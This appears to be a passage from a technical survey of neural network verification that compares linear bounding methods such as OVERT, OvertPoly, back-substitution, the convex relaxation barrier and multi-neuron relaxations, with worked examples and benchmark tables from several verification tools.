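### Enclosing a function over a grid

OVERT's many small equations keep the bounds tight but can make the final problem slow to solve. Akinwande and colleagues propose OvertPoly in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, which combines the bounds into one enclosure for each formula. One example is a car whose position changes at the rate v·cos θ, where v is its speed and θ its direction.

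OvertPoly first uses OVERT to bound cos θ and v separately. The breakpoints of these bounds define a grid in the plane of θ and v. At each grid point, OvertPoly stores a lower and an upper value for the function. It then divides each grid cell into triangles and interpolates linearly between the values at each triangle's corners. The resulting flat-faced solid, which the paper calls a polyhedral enclosure, contains the function's graph. With more variables, OvertPoly uses higher-dimensional simplices instead of triangles.

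The interpolation over a rectangular cell depends on which diagonal the cell is cut along. If the interpolation uses the exact values of xy at the corners of the unit square, one cut gives 0 at the centre and the other gives 0.5, which are also the McCormick bounds there. The true value is 0.25, so exact corner values do not ensure that the graph is enclosed. Akinwande and colleagues require the graph to lie inside the enclosure whichever way the cells are cut.

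To combine two functions, OvertPoly first puts both on the same grid. For example, it treats bounds on cos θ as bounds on a function of θ and v that doesn't change with v. Where one function lacks a grid point, OvertPoly interpolates its values. For f + g, it then adds the two lower values and the two upper values at each grid point. For f − g, the new lower value is f's lower value minus g's upper value, and the new upper value is f's upper value minus g's lower value.

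Products and quotients take three steps:

1. In each cell, replace the bounds on each function with constants, namely its smallest lower value and its largest upper value at the cell's corners.
2. Multiply or divide the resulting intervals.
3. At each grid point, keep the weakest of the bounds from all the cells that meet there.

The last step makes the result valid because every corner of a cell now has bounds at least as weak as those for the whole cell, and therefore bounds interpolated between the corners are also at least as weak. For a quotient, the bounds on the denominator must also exclude zero.

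This method is sound but loose. For xy on a grid with cells 0.1 wide, the bounds at (0.5, 0.5), where four cells meet, are 0.16 and 0.36. McCormick bounds on the same cells are exact at the grid points and at most 0.005 apart elsewhere. OvertPoly can therefore use the McCormick inequalities instead. In a test on the car over five time steps, they reduced the volume of the computed set of states by 56% but increased the running time from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds.

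### OvertPoly compared with OVERTVerify and CORA

Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with CORA and with OVERTVerify, the verifier that Sidrane and colleagues built on OVERT. CORA follows a set of states through the system step by step and encloses it in shapes that may be curved. The table gives each tool's running time and the volume of its final set of states. A smaller volume means a tighter result.

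| Benchmark | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 1.1 s, 0.0527 | 0.7 s, 0.0524 | 0.7 s, 1.84 |
| Cruise control, 6 variables | 12.3 s, 0.0134 | 110.9 s, 0.0132 | 4.8 s, 684,160 |
| TORA (a cart), 4 variables | 562 s, 0.666 | 984 s, 0.643 | Not proved, 603 |
| Car, 4 variables | 3,941 s, 0.0000156 | 16,348 s, 0.0000098 | Crashed |

CORA was the fastest on cruise control even though its set was enormous, because the property concerns only some of the variables. On TORA, where the property involves all of them, its set was too large to prove the property. The researchers estimated CORA's volumes by sampling and used the least precise settings that could prove each property, so the volumes don't show how small CORA's sets can be.

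OvertPoly was about nine times as fast as OVERTVerify on cruise control and four times as fast on the car, with slightly looser results. Its set for the car is 59% larger in volume, which in four dimensions corresponds to sides about 12% longer.

Part of this speed comes from OvertPoly recording which variables each formula depends on and leaving unrelated constraints out of each problem. Without this step, cruise control took 186 seconds, longer than OVERTVerify needed. The speedup also depends on the neural network. When the researchers trained new networks for TORA, both tools finished in about two to three seconds. With new networks for the car, OvertPoly was still four to seven times as fast, but its sets were 29% to 134% larger.

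The method for products becomes more of a disadvantage as the number of variables grows. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on an aircraft model with six variables, combining the constraints for up to 20 time steps in one problem. OVERTVerify took more than three hours for three steps, while OvertPoly took less than three hours even for 20. At 20 steps, however, OVERTVerify's sets were several orders of magnitude smaller than OvertPoly's.

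## Linear bounds for activation functions inside the network

The chord and the tangent in the braking example approximate the atoms of the query. The network adds its own nonlinear constraints, one for each neuron. A neuron with activation function σ, input x and output y adds the equation y = σ(x), which is part of the verification problem just as p ≥ v²/200 is. As with other equations, a verifier that does not treat it exactly needs both a lower and an upper bound.

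The braking query contains only two squares, but even a small network contains hundreds of neurons. The bounds on one neuron affect the bounds on later neurons, so the best line for a neuron depends on the rest of the network.

### Bounds for a ReLU

Suppose the input x of a ReLU y = max(0, x) lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and y = x. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u needs an approximation.

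The ReLU is convex, so its chord is an upper bound. The chord runs from (l, 0) to (u, u):

U(x) = u(x − l)/(u − l)

Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound for the ReLU, because αx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 otherwise.

The area between this line and the ReLU is

((1 − α)u² + αl²)/2

The area is smallest for α = 1 if u > −l and for α = 0 if u < −l. If u = −l, as on [−1, 1], every α gives the same area.

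A verifier can also keep both extreme lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Together with the chord, they enclose a triangle, which *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) describes as the tightest possible convex relaxation of a ReLU with one input. The fastest verifiers still use a single lower line, because having one line on each side lets them avoid linear programming.

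### Back-substitution

These verifiers use a procedure called back-substitution, which starts at the output and works towards the input. To find an upper bound on some linear expression in the outputs, it takes four steps:

1. Write the expression in terms of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron's output with its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
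3. Each neuron's input is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute that function and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain. Then set each input to whichever end of its interval makes the expression larger.

The sign of a weight matters because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. If y ≥ L, then −3y ≤ −3L, so an upper bound on −3y needs a lower bound on y. A negative weight has the same effect as a negation in a formula. A lower bound on the expression uses the lower line for y when the weight is positive and the upper line when it is negative.

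The braking query shows where the procedure starts. With T = 0.1 and the chord in place of the square, the negated requirement p′ < v′/2 becomes

p − 0.6v − 0.055a < 0

To rule this out, a verifier needs a lower bound on the left-hand side. The acceleration a, which is the network's output, has a negative coefficient, so the verifier needs an upper bound on a. Back-substitution gives this bound as a linear function of p and v, which the verifier can combine with the other two terms. A constant upper bound would not capture how the acceleration depends on the car's state.

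The verifier also needs l and u for each neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines. Kern and colleagues explain that verifiers get these by running the same procedure for every neuron in the earlier layers, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Back-substitution is much faster than a linear programming solver and, under mild conditions, gives the same result with the same two lines per neuron. Bounds with several segments would be tighter, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* that the number of constraints then grows exponentially from layer to layer.

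### Equal areas, different results

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

This is simply y = x, so its maximum is 1. The first neuron has a positive weight, so back-substitution uses its upper line, (x + 1)/2. The second has a negative weight, so it uses the lower line α(−x). Together they give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx

The right-hand side has its maximum, 1 + α, at x = 1. This bound is exact for α = 0 and twice the true maximum for α = 1, even though the area between the lower line and the ReLU is ½ for every α.

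It would be wrong to conclude that α = 0 is always the best choice on this range. The two-neuron network from the beginning, y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), also has a maximum of 1. For x between 0 and 2 its first neuron is always on, and the input of its second neuron runs from −1 to 1. Back-substitution gives

y ≤ x − 2α(x − 1)

The right-hand side is 2α at x = 0 and 2 − 2α at x = 2. Setting α = ½ minimizes the larger of these two values.

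| Slope α | Area at the neuron | Bound for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | Bound for ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

To prove that y never exceeds 1.2, a verifier must use a slope of at most 0.2 for the first network and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. No rule based only on a single neuron's range can choose a slope that works for both.

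### Sigmoid-like functions

For S-shaped functions, a smaller area between the bounds can even give a worse result. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both in [−1, 1]. Its two sigmoid neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both range over [−2, 2]. The classifier assigns all inputs to the same class if a certain difference between two outputs is always positive.

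The lines with the smallest area between them are 0.204x + 0.527 and 0.204x + 0.472, which are 0.055 apart. With these lines, the difference ranges from −0.079 to 6.073, so the proof fails. Zhang and colleagues then use the tangent at the right end as the upper line and the tangent at the left end as the lower line. These tangents are about 0.34 apart, but they narrow the range to between 0.177 and 5.817, which proves the property.

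The reason is that the two lines are inaccurate in different places. At x = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.881, the tangent is exact and the small-area line is at 0.935. In the middle of the range, the small-area line has an error of 0.03, compared to 0.17 for the tangent. Back-substitution ends with a linear function of x₁ and x₂, which takes its largest and smallest values at corners of the input square. At every corner, one neuron's input is at an end of its range and the other's is 0, so it makes sense that the best lines for this network are a mixture of the two kinds. They give a range from 0.307 to 5.693.

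The same problem affects real tools. Zhang and colleagues compared three published ways of drawing the lines on 20 sigmoid networks. They measured the certified radius, the largest change to the pixels for which a tool can prove that the classification stays the same. VeriNet, which minimises the area, had the largest average radius on 13 networks, and DeepCert had the largest on the other seven. Their average radii never differed by more than about 3%.

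Zhang and colleagues distinguish tightness at each neuron from tightness across the whole network. An approximation is network-wise tightest if no other choice of lines gives a narrower range for any output. With one hidden layer, they can search for it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the lines in the direction that improves the output bound. With more layers, the lines in one layer change the ranges in the next, and the search may stop at a choice that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

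For deeper networks, they propose a rule for single neurons. The upper line must meet the curve at the right end of the range and the lower line at the left end, and among such lines the rule picks the pair that encloses the least area. They prove that this gives the network-wise tightest result if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's weights in the first layer have the same sign. In such a network, all neurons reach their largest values at the same corner of the input box, and every upper line is exact there. This case is easy, since running the network at that corner already gives the largest value of each output.

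On all 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, the rule gave a larger average radius than the best of the three older tools, by 2% to 61%. (The 251% improvement in the paper's abstract refers to how much the radius varies between images.) On networks with ordinary weights, the rule's average radius was 0.6% to 35% larger than the best older tool's on all 11 convolutional networks, but 7% to 12% smaller on the nine fully connected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be closer to the case in the theorem, but they cannot predict which rule will do best on a given network.

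One response is to tune the lines for each problem. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* by searching for the points where the tangents touch the curve. All neurons in the network share two settings, a starting point and a factor by which the point moves until the tangent is valid. A general-purpose tuning program chooses both settings to maximize the lower bound on the network's output. This improved the bound by 25% on average over the previous best method.

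### Optimising every slope

Kern and colleagues go further and adjust a separate slope for each bounding line of each neuron. As described earlier, they fix a slope and compute the smallest shift that makes the line a valid bound. This suits gradient descent because every slope the search tries gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. A poor choice of slopes can only make the verifier fail to prove a true property.

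In the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the output bound is 1 + α, so gradient descent would lower the slope α to 0. In a larger network, the output bound depends on thousands of slopes, and the method takes 20 gradient descent steps for each output bound.

The search works well only if it stays among useful slopes. For a ReLU, these are the values of α from 0 to 1, but other functions can have a much narrower interval. In one example with LogLog, an S-shaped activation function, it runs from 0.057 to 0.125. A step of 0.1 would be harmless for a ReLU but could skip the whole interval here. Kern and colleagues therefore let the search adjust an unrestricted number, which a sigmoid function converts into a slope inside the interval. With this conversion, the method verified 32 of 100 images on a LogLog network, compared with 24 when the search adjusted the slopes directly and 25 when it could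 use a wider interval of slopes.

The main experiments tested networks that recognise handwritten digits on 100 images each, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its full scale. The table gives the number of images for which each method proved that the classification could not change. α-CROWN is the slope-optimising method that α,β-CROWN builds on. The example-guided method prepares its lines in advance. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack program found no counterexample, and no sound method could verify more images than this.

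| Activation function | Example-guided | α-CROWN | Kern and colleagues, initial slopes | Kern and colleagues, optimised | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 11 | 9 | 81 | 86 | 95 |
| Mish | 28 | 6 | 63 | 66 | 92 |
| AtanSq | 16 | 3 | 18 | 25 | 88 |
| GELU | 70 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 92 |

Kern and colleagues report up to 7.8 times as many verified properties, a figure that appears to come from the counts of 86 and 11 for LiSHT, the function x·tanh(x). Most of that advantage was present before the slopes were optimised. The example-guided method falls back on less precise bounds when a neuron's range lies outside those it prepared for, which may explain its low score. α-CROWN breaks functions for which it has no dedicated bounds into elementary operations, which can make the bounds loose. The new method's lead over α-CROWN is small for GELU, for which α-CROWN has dedicated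 bounds. On two larger networks with sigmoid and tanh neurons, the best version of the new method verified 33 and 21 images, and α-CROWN verified 33 and 20.

Optimisation helped less on networks that classify colour photographs. It added two images for LogLog and at most one for each of the other five functions. Kern and colleagues suspect that the neurons' ranges were narrower in these networks, which leaves less room to choose a slope.

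### The convex relaxation barrier

Even with the best slopes, bounding each neuron separately can leave the bound on the output loose. Consider y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) again, but let x run from −1 to 2. The true maximum is still 1, at x = 1. The first neuron is no longer always on, so its upper bound is the chord 2(x + 1)/3. At x = 1, the bounds allow the first neuron to output 4/3 and the second to output 0, so the upper bound on y is at least 4/3.

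Replacing the single lower line with the full triangle doesn't help, because the point with outputs 4/3 and 0 lies inside both neurons' triangles. Optimising the slope also gives exactly 4/3, at α = 1/3. The bound is loose because the triangles constrain each neuron separately, so they allow a pair of outputs that no single input produces.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to a large family of methods. They proved that no method that replaces each layer's activation functions with convex constraints can give tighter bounds than the one that uses the smallest convex set for each function. For a ReLU, that set is the triangle. They also proved that a second family of methods, which solve the dual of the original optimisation problem, has the same limit for ReLUs and most other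 common activation functions.

To measure how much the limit matters, they computed the best possible result in this family for ReLU networks. They solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for three digit-recognition networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The percentages bound the share of test images that the network would misclassify after some permitted change to the pixels.

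| Training | Largest pixel change | Proven lower bound | Upper bound, exact solver | Upper bound, best triangles | Upper bound, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For easy verification | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact solver had an hour per image and often ran out of time on the first two networks, so the true share lies between the lower bound and the exact solver's upper bound. In the second row, the exact solver proved 65.6% of the images safe, while the best triangles proved only 38.4%. At least 27% of all images were therefore safe but not proved so by the triangles. The slower computation of the best triangles improved on the fast method by about ten percentage points, but most of the gap to the exact solver remained.

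Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii on ten images of digits. For networks trained normally or on attacked images, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. The true radius may lie anywhere between the two values, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the triangles.

The barrier is less severe for some networks than for others. The network in the last row of the table was trained to be easier to verify, and even the fast method came within four percentage points of the true value.

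### Using all the inputs of one neuron

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues overcame the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. Their relaxation describes a ReLU in terms of the individual inputs to its weighted sum, whereas a triangle uses only the sum itself.

For example, let y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum runs from −2 to 2, so the chord is (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the sum is 0 and the chord allows y to be as high as 1, although the true value is 0. But two other upper bounds are also valid:

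y ≤ x₁ + 1 and y ≤ x₂ + 1

The first bound holds because x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + 1 ≥ 0, and the second holds for the same reason with the inputs swapped. At the point in question, the second bound gives y ≤ 0, which is exact.

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues can find the one that a given point violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs, so they don't need to list them all. They built this search into a variant of back-substitution, and report that it verified more than the best method restricted to triangles.

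This relaxation gives nothing new for the network with the bound of 4/3, because each of its neurons has only one input. That case needs a constraint that involves both neurons.

### Bounds over several neurons

Let n₁ = ReLU(x) and n₂ = ReLU(x − 1) be the outputs of the two neurons, with x still between −1 and 2. The following constraint then holds for every x:

n₁ − n₂ ≤ 1

To check it, consider the second neuron's two states. If it is off, x is at most 1, so n₁ is at most 1 and n₂ is 0. If it is on, n₁ − n₂ = x − (x − 1) = 1. The constraint excludes the impossible outputs 4/3 and 0. Since n₂ is never negative, it also gives

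y = n₁ − 2n₂ ≤ 1 − n₂ ≤ 1

which is the exact maximum.

Because such constraints take a lot of computation to produce for a whole network, Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, produce them for only two or three neurons in one layer at a time. They choose the neurons by adapting a scoring rule that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases. They consider sums and differences of the chosen neurons' outputs, each corrected by a linear function of the neurons' inputs. The number of combinations rises from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

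For each combination, the method looks for the smallest constant that makes the inequality valid. It computes a bound for every pattern of on and off states and keeps the weakest, as the check above did for both states of the second neuron. A linear programming solver then uses the new inequalities to narrow the ranges of the network's neurons.

In Shmuel and Katz's example, the property holds if a small network's output is never negative. Single-neuron bounds give a minimum output of −0.15, so they can't prove the property. Eight inequalities over two neurons raise the minimum to 0.1, which proves it. Twelve inequalities covering nearly all the neurons give the same result.

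They added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on 344 queries about digit-recognition networks, with a time limit of just under four hours each. Marabou used the new inequalities only at the start of each query and ordinary single-neuron bounds after that. A query counted as solved if Marabou proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Network | Queries | Single-neuron bounds | Bounds over a few neurons | Bounds over nearly all neurons |
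|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Nearly two thirds of the improvement over single-neuron bounds comes from the network with eight layers of 100 neurons. The network with products and softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, is an exception. Bounds over nearly all its neurons solved every query but took almost two hours on average, compared with less than a minute for the partial method on the queries it solved.

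The extra inequalities usually took more time than they saved on easy queries. The networks are small, with at most 800 hidden neurons, and Shmuel and Katz themselves wrote the version that covers nearly all neurons. They leave a comparison with established multi-neuron methods, such as PRIMA, to future work.

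## How tightness affects the number of spurious counterexamples

Bounds are tight if they lie close to the function they bound. A sound verifier is precise if it rarely fails to prove a true property and rarely reports a spurious counterexample. Precision depends partly on tightness, but also on the query, the network and how the verifier combines its constraints.

If new bounds lie between the old bounds and the function everywhere on the range, every solution of the new weakened query also solves the old one, so the new bounds can remove spurious counterexamples but cannot add any. Bounds with more segments often don't meet this condition, because they are closer to the function in most places but further away in a few.

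### Where spurious points can lie

In the braking query, the atom p ≥ v²/200, with p and v both between 0 and 100, is the assumption, so the verifier overapproximates it with tangents. Any spurious point this causes lies below the curve but on or above the tangents.

The area below the curve is 100³/600, or about 1,666.7. The tangent v/2 − 12.5 is negative for speeds under 25, and p is never negative, so the area below the tangent is a triangle from v = 25 to v = 100. Its area is 75 × 37.5/2, or about 1,406.3. The difference, 260.4, is the area that the tangent admits but the atom excludes.

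With two segments, the range splits at 50 and the tangents touch the curve at 25 and 75. With four segments, they touch it at 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. The requirement needs chords instead of tangents, and its spurious points lie between the curve and the chords.

| Segments | Area wrongly admitted by tangents | Area between curve and chords |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260.4 | 833.3 |
| 2 | 84.6 | 208.3 |
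| 4 | 23.6 | 52.1 |

Doubling the number of chords divides the area by four. The tangents improve slightly more slowly because the limit p ≥ 0 already removes part of the single tangent's error.

However, the two tangents are looser than the single tangent at all speeds between 37.5 and 62.5. At a speed of 50, for example, the single tangent touches the curve and requires a distance of 12.5, while the two tangents meet and require only 9.375. The two tangents wrongly admit 84.6 square units, 39.1 of which the single tangent excluded.

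A verifier can avoid this by keeping the old tangent and joining it to the new ones with "and", which leaves an area of 45.6. Chords have the same problem when their breakpoints move. Two chords of equal width meet the curve at a speed of 50, where a distance of 12.5 is enough. Three chords of equal width have their breakpoints at 33.3 and 66.7, so they require a distance of 13.9 at that speed.

### Which of these points the network produces

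The area is the size of the region where spurious counterexamples could occur. For one to occur, the network's decision in some state must also satisfy the rest of the weakened query.

At a closing speed of 60, the network from the earlier example brakes fully at distances below 25 and chooses a = 0 at distances from 25 to 35. All its decisions inside the invariant are safe. The table shows which starting distances up to 35 are spurious counterexamples when the verifier uses as many tangents for the assumption as chords for the requirement.

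| Segments | While braking | While a = 0 | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 to 25 | 25 to 35 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 16.875 to 18 | 25 to 26 | 2.125 |
| 4 | 17.97 to 18 | None | 0.03 |

With two segments, for example, the chords require a distance of 20 at a speed of 60. A car that starts at 25.5 and doesn't brake ends up at 19.5. This counts as a violation in the weakened query, although the car needs only 18.

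A more cautious network that brakes fully at every distance up to 35 would have no spurious counterexamples in the third column. With two segments, its total would be 1.125 instead of 2.125, although the bounds and their areas are the same for both networks.

The second column also shows the effect of the tangents' loose spot. If the verifier kept the two chords but went back to a single tangent, the first network's total would fall from 2.125 to 1.5. The tangents with the smaller area produce more spurious counterexamples here because this example covers only a speed of 60, where the single tangent is more accurate.

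Using more chords can eliminate the spurious counterexamples caused by the requirement if the network leaves some margin. For example, if the network always leaves at least 1 more than the necessary distance, four equal chords cause no spurious counterexamples because they are at most 0.78 too high. Three chords may still cause some, since they can be 1.39 too high. Using more tangents cannot eliminate the spurious counterexamples caused by the assumption, because any inexact overapproximation of it admits states from which even full braking fails.

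### The cruise-control experiment

Teuber and colleagues used N3V, their implementation of Mosaic, to measure the effect of tightness for three cruise-control networks. The small network has two layers of 64 ReLUs and the large one has four. The third is the large network after further training on states where it had made unsafe decisions. The distance ranged from 0 to 100 and the relative velocity from −200 to 200.

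N3V collects counterexamples in regions. A region is a set of inputs on which the network behaves as a single linear function and which contains at least one solution of a linear query. An exact check then discards the spurious regions. The researchers ran N3V without linear approximation of the nonlinear atoms, and then with OVERT's setting for the number of line segments on each convex or concave part of a function at 1, 2 and 3. They report the number of discarded regions only for the large network before retraining.

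| OVERT setting | Small network | Large network | Large network, retrained | Spurious regions, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approximation | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| 1 | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| 2 | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| 3 | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

Even the coarsest approximation helped on all three networks. On the large network, it removed two thirds of the spurious regions and cut the time by more than half. The gain was smaller on the small network. Teuber and colleagues attribute this to the small network having fewer counterexample regions to discard, while constructing the approximation takes a larger share of the total time.

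The other results follow no regular pattern. On the large network, setting 2 gave nearly as many spurious regions as no approximation, and took longer. Setting 3 gave the fewest spurious regions but was slower than setting 1.

Teuber and colleagues suspect two causes. First, finer approximations produce more linear queries, each of which adds some overhead. Second, their linear replacement for max and min in OVERT's bounds may sometimes make the result looser than at a lower setting. They leave a closer analysis to future work.

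The first cause explains longer running times, but more queries could also raise the number of regions directly. Suppose the network is linear on a patch of inputs with speeds from 40 to 60, and the patch contains spurious points on both sides of 50. With one segment, N3V can report the patch as one region. A breakpoint at 50 splits the inputs between two queries, so N3V can report the patch twice, once for each query, even if the new bounds remove most of the spurious points. The number of regions can therefore rise even when their total area falls.

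Cutting alone probably doesn't explain the results, though. It would have to split each region into about three to account for the increase from 1,889 to 5,604. Setting 3 should also cut the inputs at least as finely as setting 2, yet it produced only 1,306. It seems more likely that the bounds at setting 2 were looser in places that matter for this network. The change to OVERT's bounds or a shift in the breakpoints, as in the tangent example, could have caused this. The total area of the discarded regions at each setting would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only their number.

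The retrained network has the same architecture as the original and faces the same query with the same approximations, but setting 2 was its fastest setting and the original's slowest. Unless this difference is noise, it must come from the networks' decisions. Teuber and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so small differences in time may mean little, but a factor of four is probably not noise.

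They used setting 1 for most of their other experiments. In airborne collision avoidance, this left spurious counterexamples for the network that takes over after the advisory "do not climb", even though that network is safe. N3V could prove its safety only with the exact check. It is unknown whether a finer setting would have been enough.

### OVERT compared with NNV and dReal

Sidrane and colleagues instead made their bounds tight from the start, with a relative error below 2% in every experiment. They compared OVERT with two other tools on two control problems, limiting each run to 12 hours.

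The first problem is an inverted pendulum controlled by a network with two layers of 25 neurons. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.2 radians, and the property is that the angle never falls below −0.2167 radians in 25 time steps. The second problem covers 15 steps of TORA, a cart with a rotating weight inside that keeps it near its starting position.

OVERT can compute a set that contains all reachable states, as NNV can, or search directly for a violation, as dReal does. dReal needs no linear bounds because it can handle a sine almost exactly.

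| Problem | NNV, sets | OVERT, sets | dReal, direct search | OVERT, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Not proved, 483 s | Proved, 99 s | Timed out | Proved, 77 s |
| TORA | Timed out | Proved, 232 s | Proved, 12,655 s | Proved, 79 s |

On the pendulum, NNV finished, but its sets were too loose to prove the property. During the first 20 steps, the sides of these sets were up to 1,000 or even 10,000 times as long as those of OVERT's sets. In the last five steps, NNV's sets no longer contained the states the pendulum actually reaches, which Sidrane and colleagues attribute to numerical errors. On TORA, NNV was tracking almost two million separate pieces by the eighth step.

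This comparison favours OVERT in some respects. NNV was designed for systems that evolve continuously, and Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for discrete time steps. They also did not let either tool split the starting set into smaller parts, although splitting usually tightens the results. More importantly for tightness, OVERT combined the constraints for several time steps and NNV did not, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from tight bounds on the sine.

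dReal's results show that tightness is not enough by itself. Its treatment of the sine is far more accurate than any bound with a 2% error, but it could not handle the many on/off choices in the network efficiently. OVERT's small loss of accuracy made it possible to use a mixed-integer solver, which is much better at such choices.

### Boxes at each time step

Computing a box after each time step can produce spurious counterexamples even if all the bounds are exact.

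Suppose a car has a closing speed of 50 and is at a distance between 14 and 34. The network chooses a = 5p − 170, so it brakes fully at a distance of 14 and not at all at 34. After T = 0.1, the car is in one of these states:

| Starting distance | Acceleration | New distance | New speed | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −100 | 9.5 | 40 | 8 |
| 24 | −50 | 19.25 | 45 | 10.125 |
| 34 | 0 | 29 | 50 | 12.5 |

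The car can still stop in time from every new state, but the smallest box around these states contains all distances from 9.5 to 29 and all speeds from 40 to 50. One corner of the box combines a distance of 9.5 with a speed of 50, at which the car would need a distance of 12.5 to stop. This state never occurs, because only cars that have braked hard are that close. Tighter bounds on the squaring function would not remove this corner from the box.

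OVERT combines the constraints for several time steps. For the second step, it adds another copy of the network and the equations of motion, with the new distance and speed as inputs. It keeps the equations that link these two values to the starting distance, so the solver has to find one starting distance that produces both values, and no starting distance produces 9.5 and 50.

OVERT alternates between the step-by-step method, which Sidrane and colleagues call concrete, and the combined one, which they call symbolic. For the pendulum, it computes boxes step by step but uses the combined constraints at steps 10, 20 and 25. At step 20, for example, it discards the boxes from steps 11 to 19 and computes a new one directly from the box at step 10.

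The intermediate boxes are still necessary because OVERT needs a range for every variable before it can compute linear bounds. A box that is too large makes the bounds for its step looser than necessary, even though the symbolic method prevents the box's impossible states from becoming starting states for the next step.

Sidrane and colleagues tested two networks on the pendulum. The step-by-step boxes were too loose to prove the property for either network, but the combined method proved it for both. For the larger network, the combined method took just under twelve minutes, compared with under four for the boxes. The improvement was modest on their cruise-control problem, which they attribute to the system's behaviour. It was also smaller on TORA and on a model of a car, partly because these problems were so complex that OVERT had to return to a box every five steps.

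Searching directly for a violation avoids the final box as well. The tool adds the negated property to the combined constraints and checks whether any solution exists. This was also faster in these experiments: for example, it took less than nine minutes for the largest TORA network, compared with more than 18 hours for computing the sets. One reason may be that a box requires a separate minimum and maximum for every variable, while a direct search needs only one query per time step.

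### What extra segments cost

Sidrane and colleagues could use such tight bounds because, as they observed, extra segments slowed the solver much less than extra neurons did. They don't give running times for different numbers of segments, so the size of this effect is unclear.

Later experiments by Akinwande and colleagues in *Polyhedral Enclosures* partly support the observation. Their compact encoding, which needs far fewer binary variables for the bounds, cut the running time from 520 to 354 seconds on TORA and from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds on the car. They conclude from these moderate gains that the number of binary variables is not the main reason for long running times.

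But the same seems to apply to the variables from the neurons. With tighter ranges for the neurons, 73 of the 126 uncertain ReLUs in the TORA network turned out to be always on or always off, so they no longer needed a binary variable. This reduced the running time by only 13%. The car's network had only five uncertain ReLUs, yet the car took much longer than TORA, probably because of its equations of motion, which multiply the speed by a sine and a cosine, and the number of time steps that the tool combines. The rule that segments add less running time than neurons may therefore not hold for systems with complicated physics.

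The effect of additional segments on runtime also depends on the verifier. A mixed-integer solver receives all the segments in one problem and can rule out many combinations at once. N3V turns them into separate linear queries and has to start the network verifier for each one. This may be why additional segments seemed to add little runtime in OVERT but sometimes slowed N3V down.

### Looser bounds that prove more

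A verifier that saves time by using looser bounds can use that time to split the problem into smaller parts, where narrower ranges make the bounds tighter again. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues use this idea in a tool called CLIPPER, which propagates linear bounds through the network and the equations of motion together, over all time steps. If the result is too loose, CLIPPER splits the range of either a state variable or a neuron's input and tries again on both parts.

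The tests used 12 problems from the 2025 edition of a competition for verifying control systems. The property holds in eight of them, so a perfectly precise tool would prove all eight. "Inconclusive" includes errors as well as results that were too imprecise.

| Tool | Proved | Inconclusive | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| immrax | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 0 | 5 |
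| OVERTVerify | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 7 | 0 |

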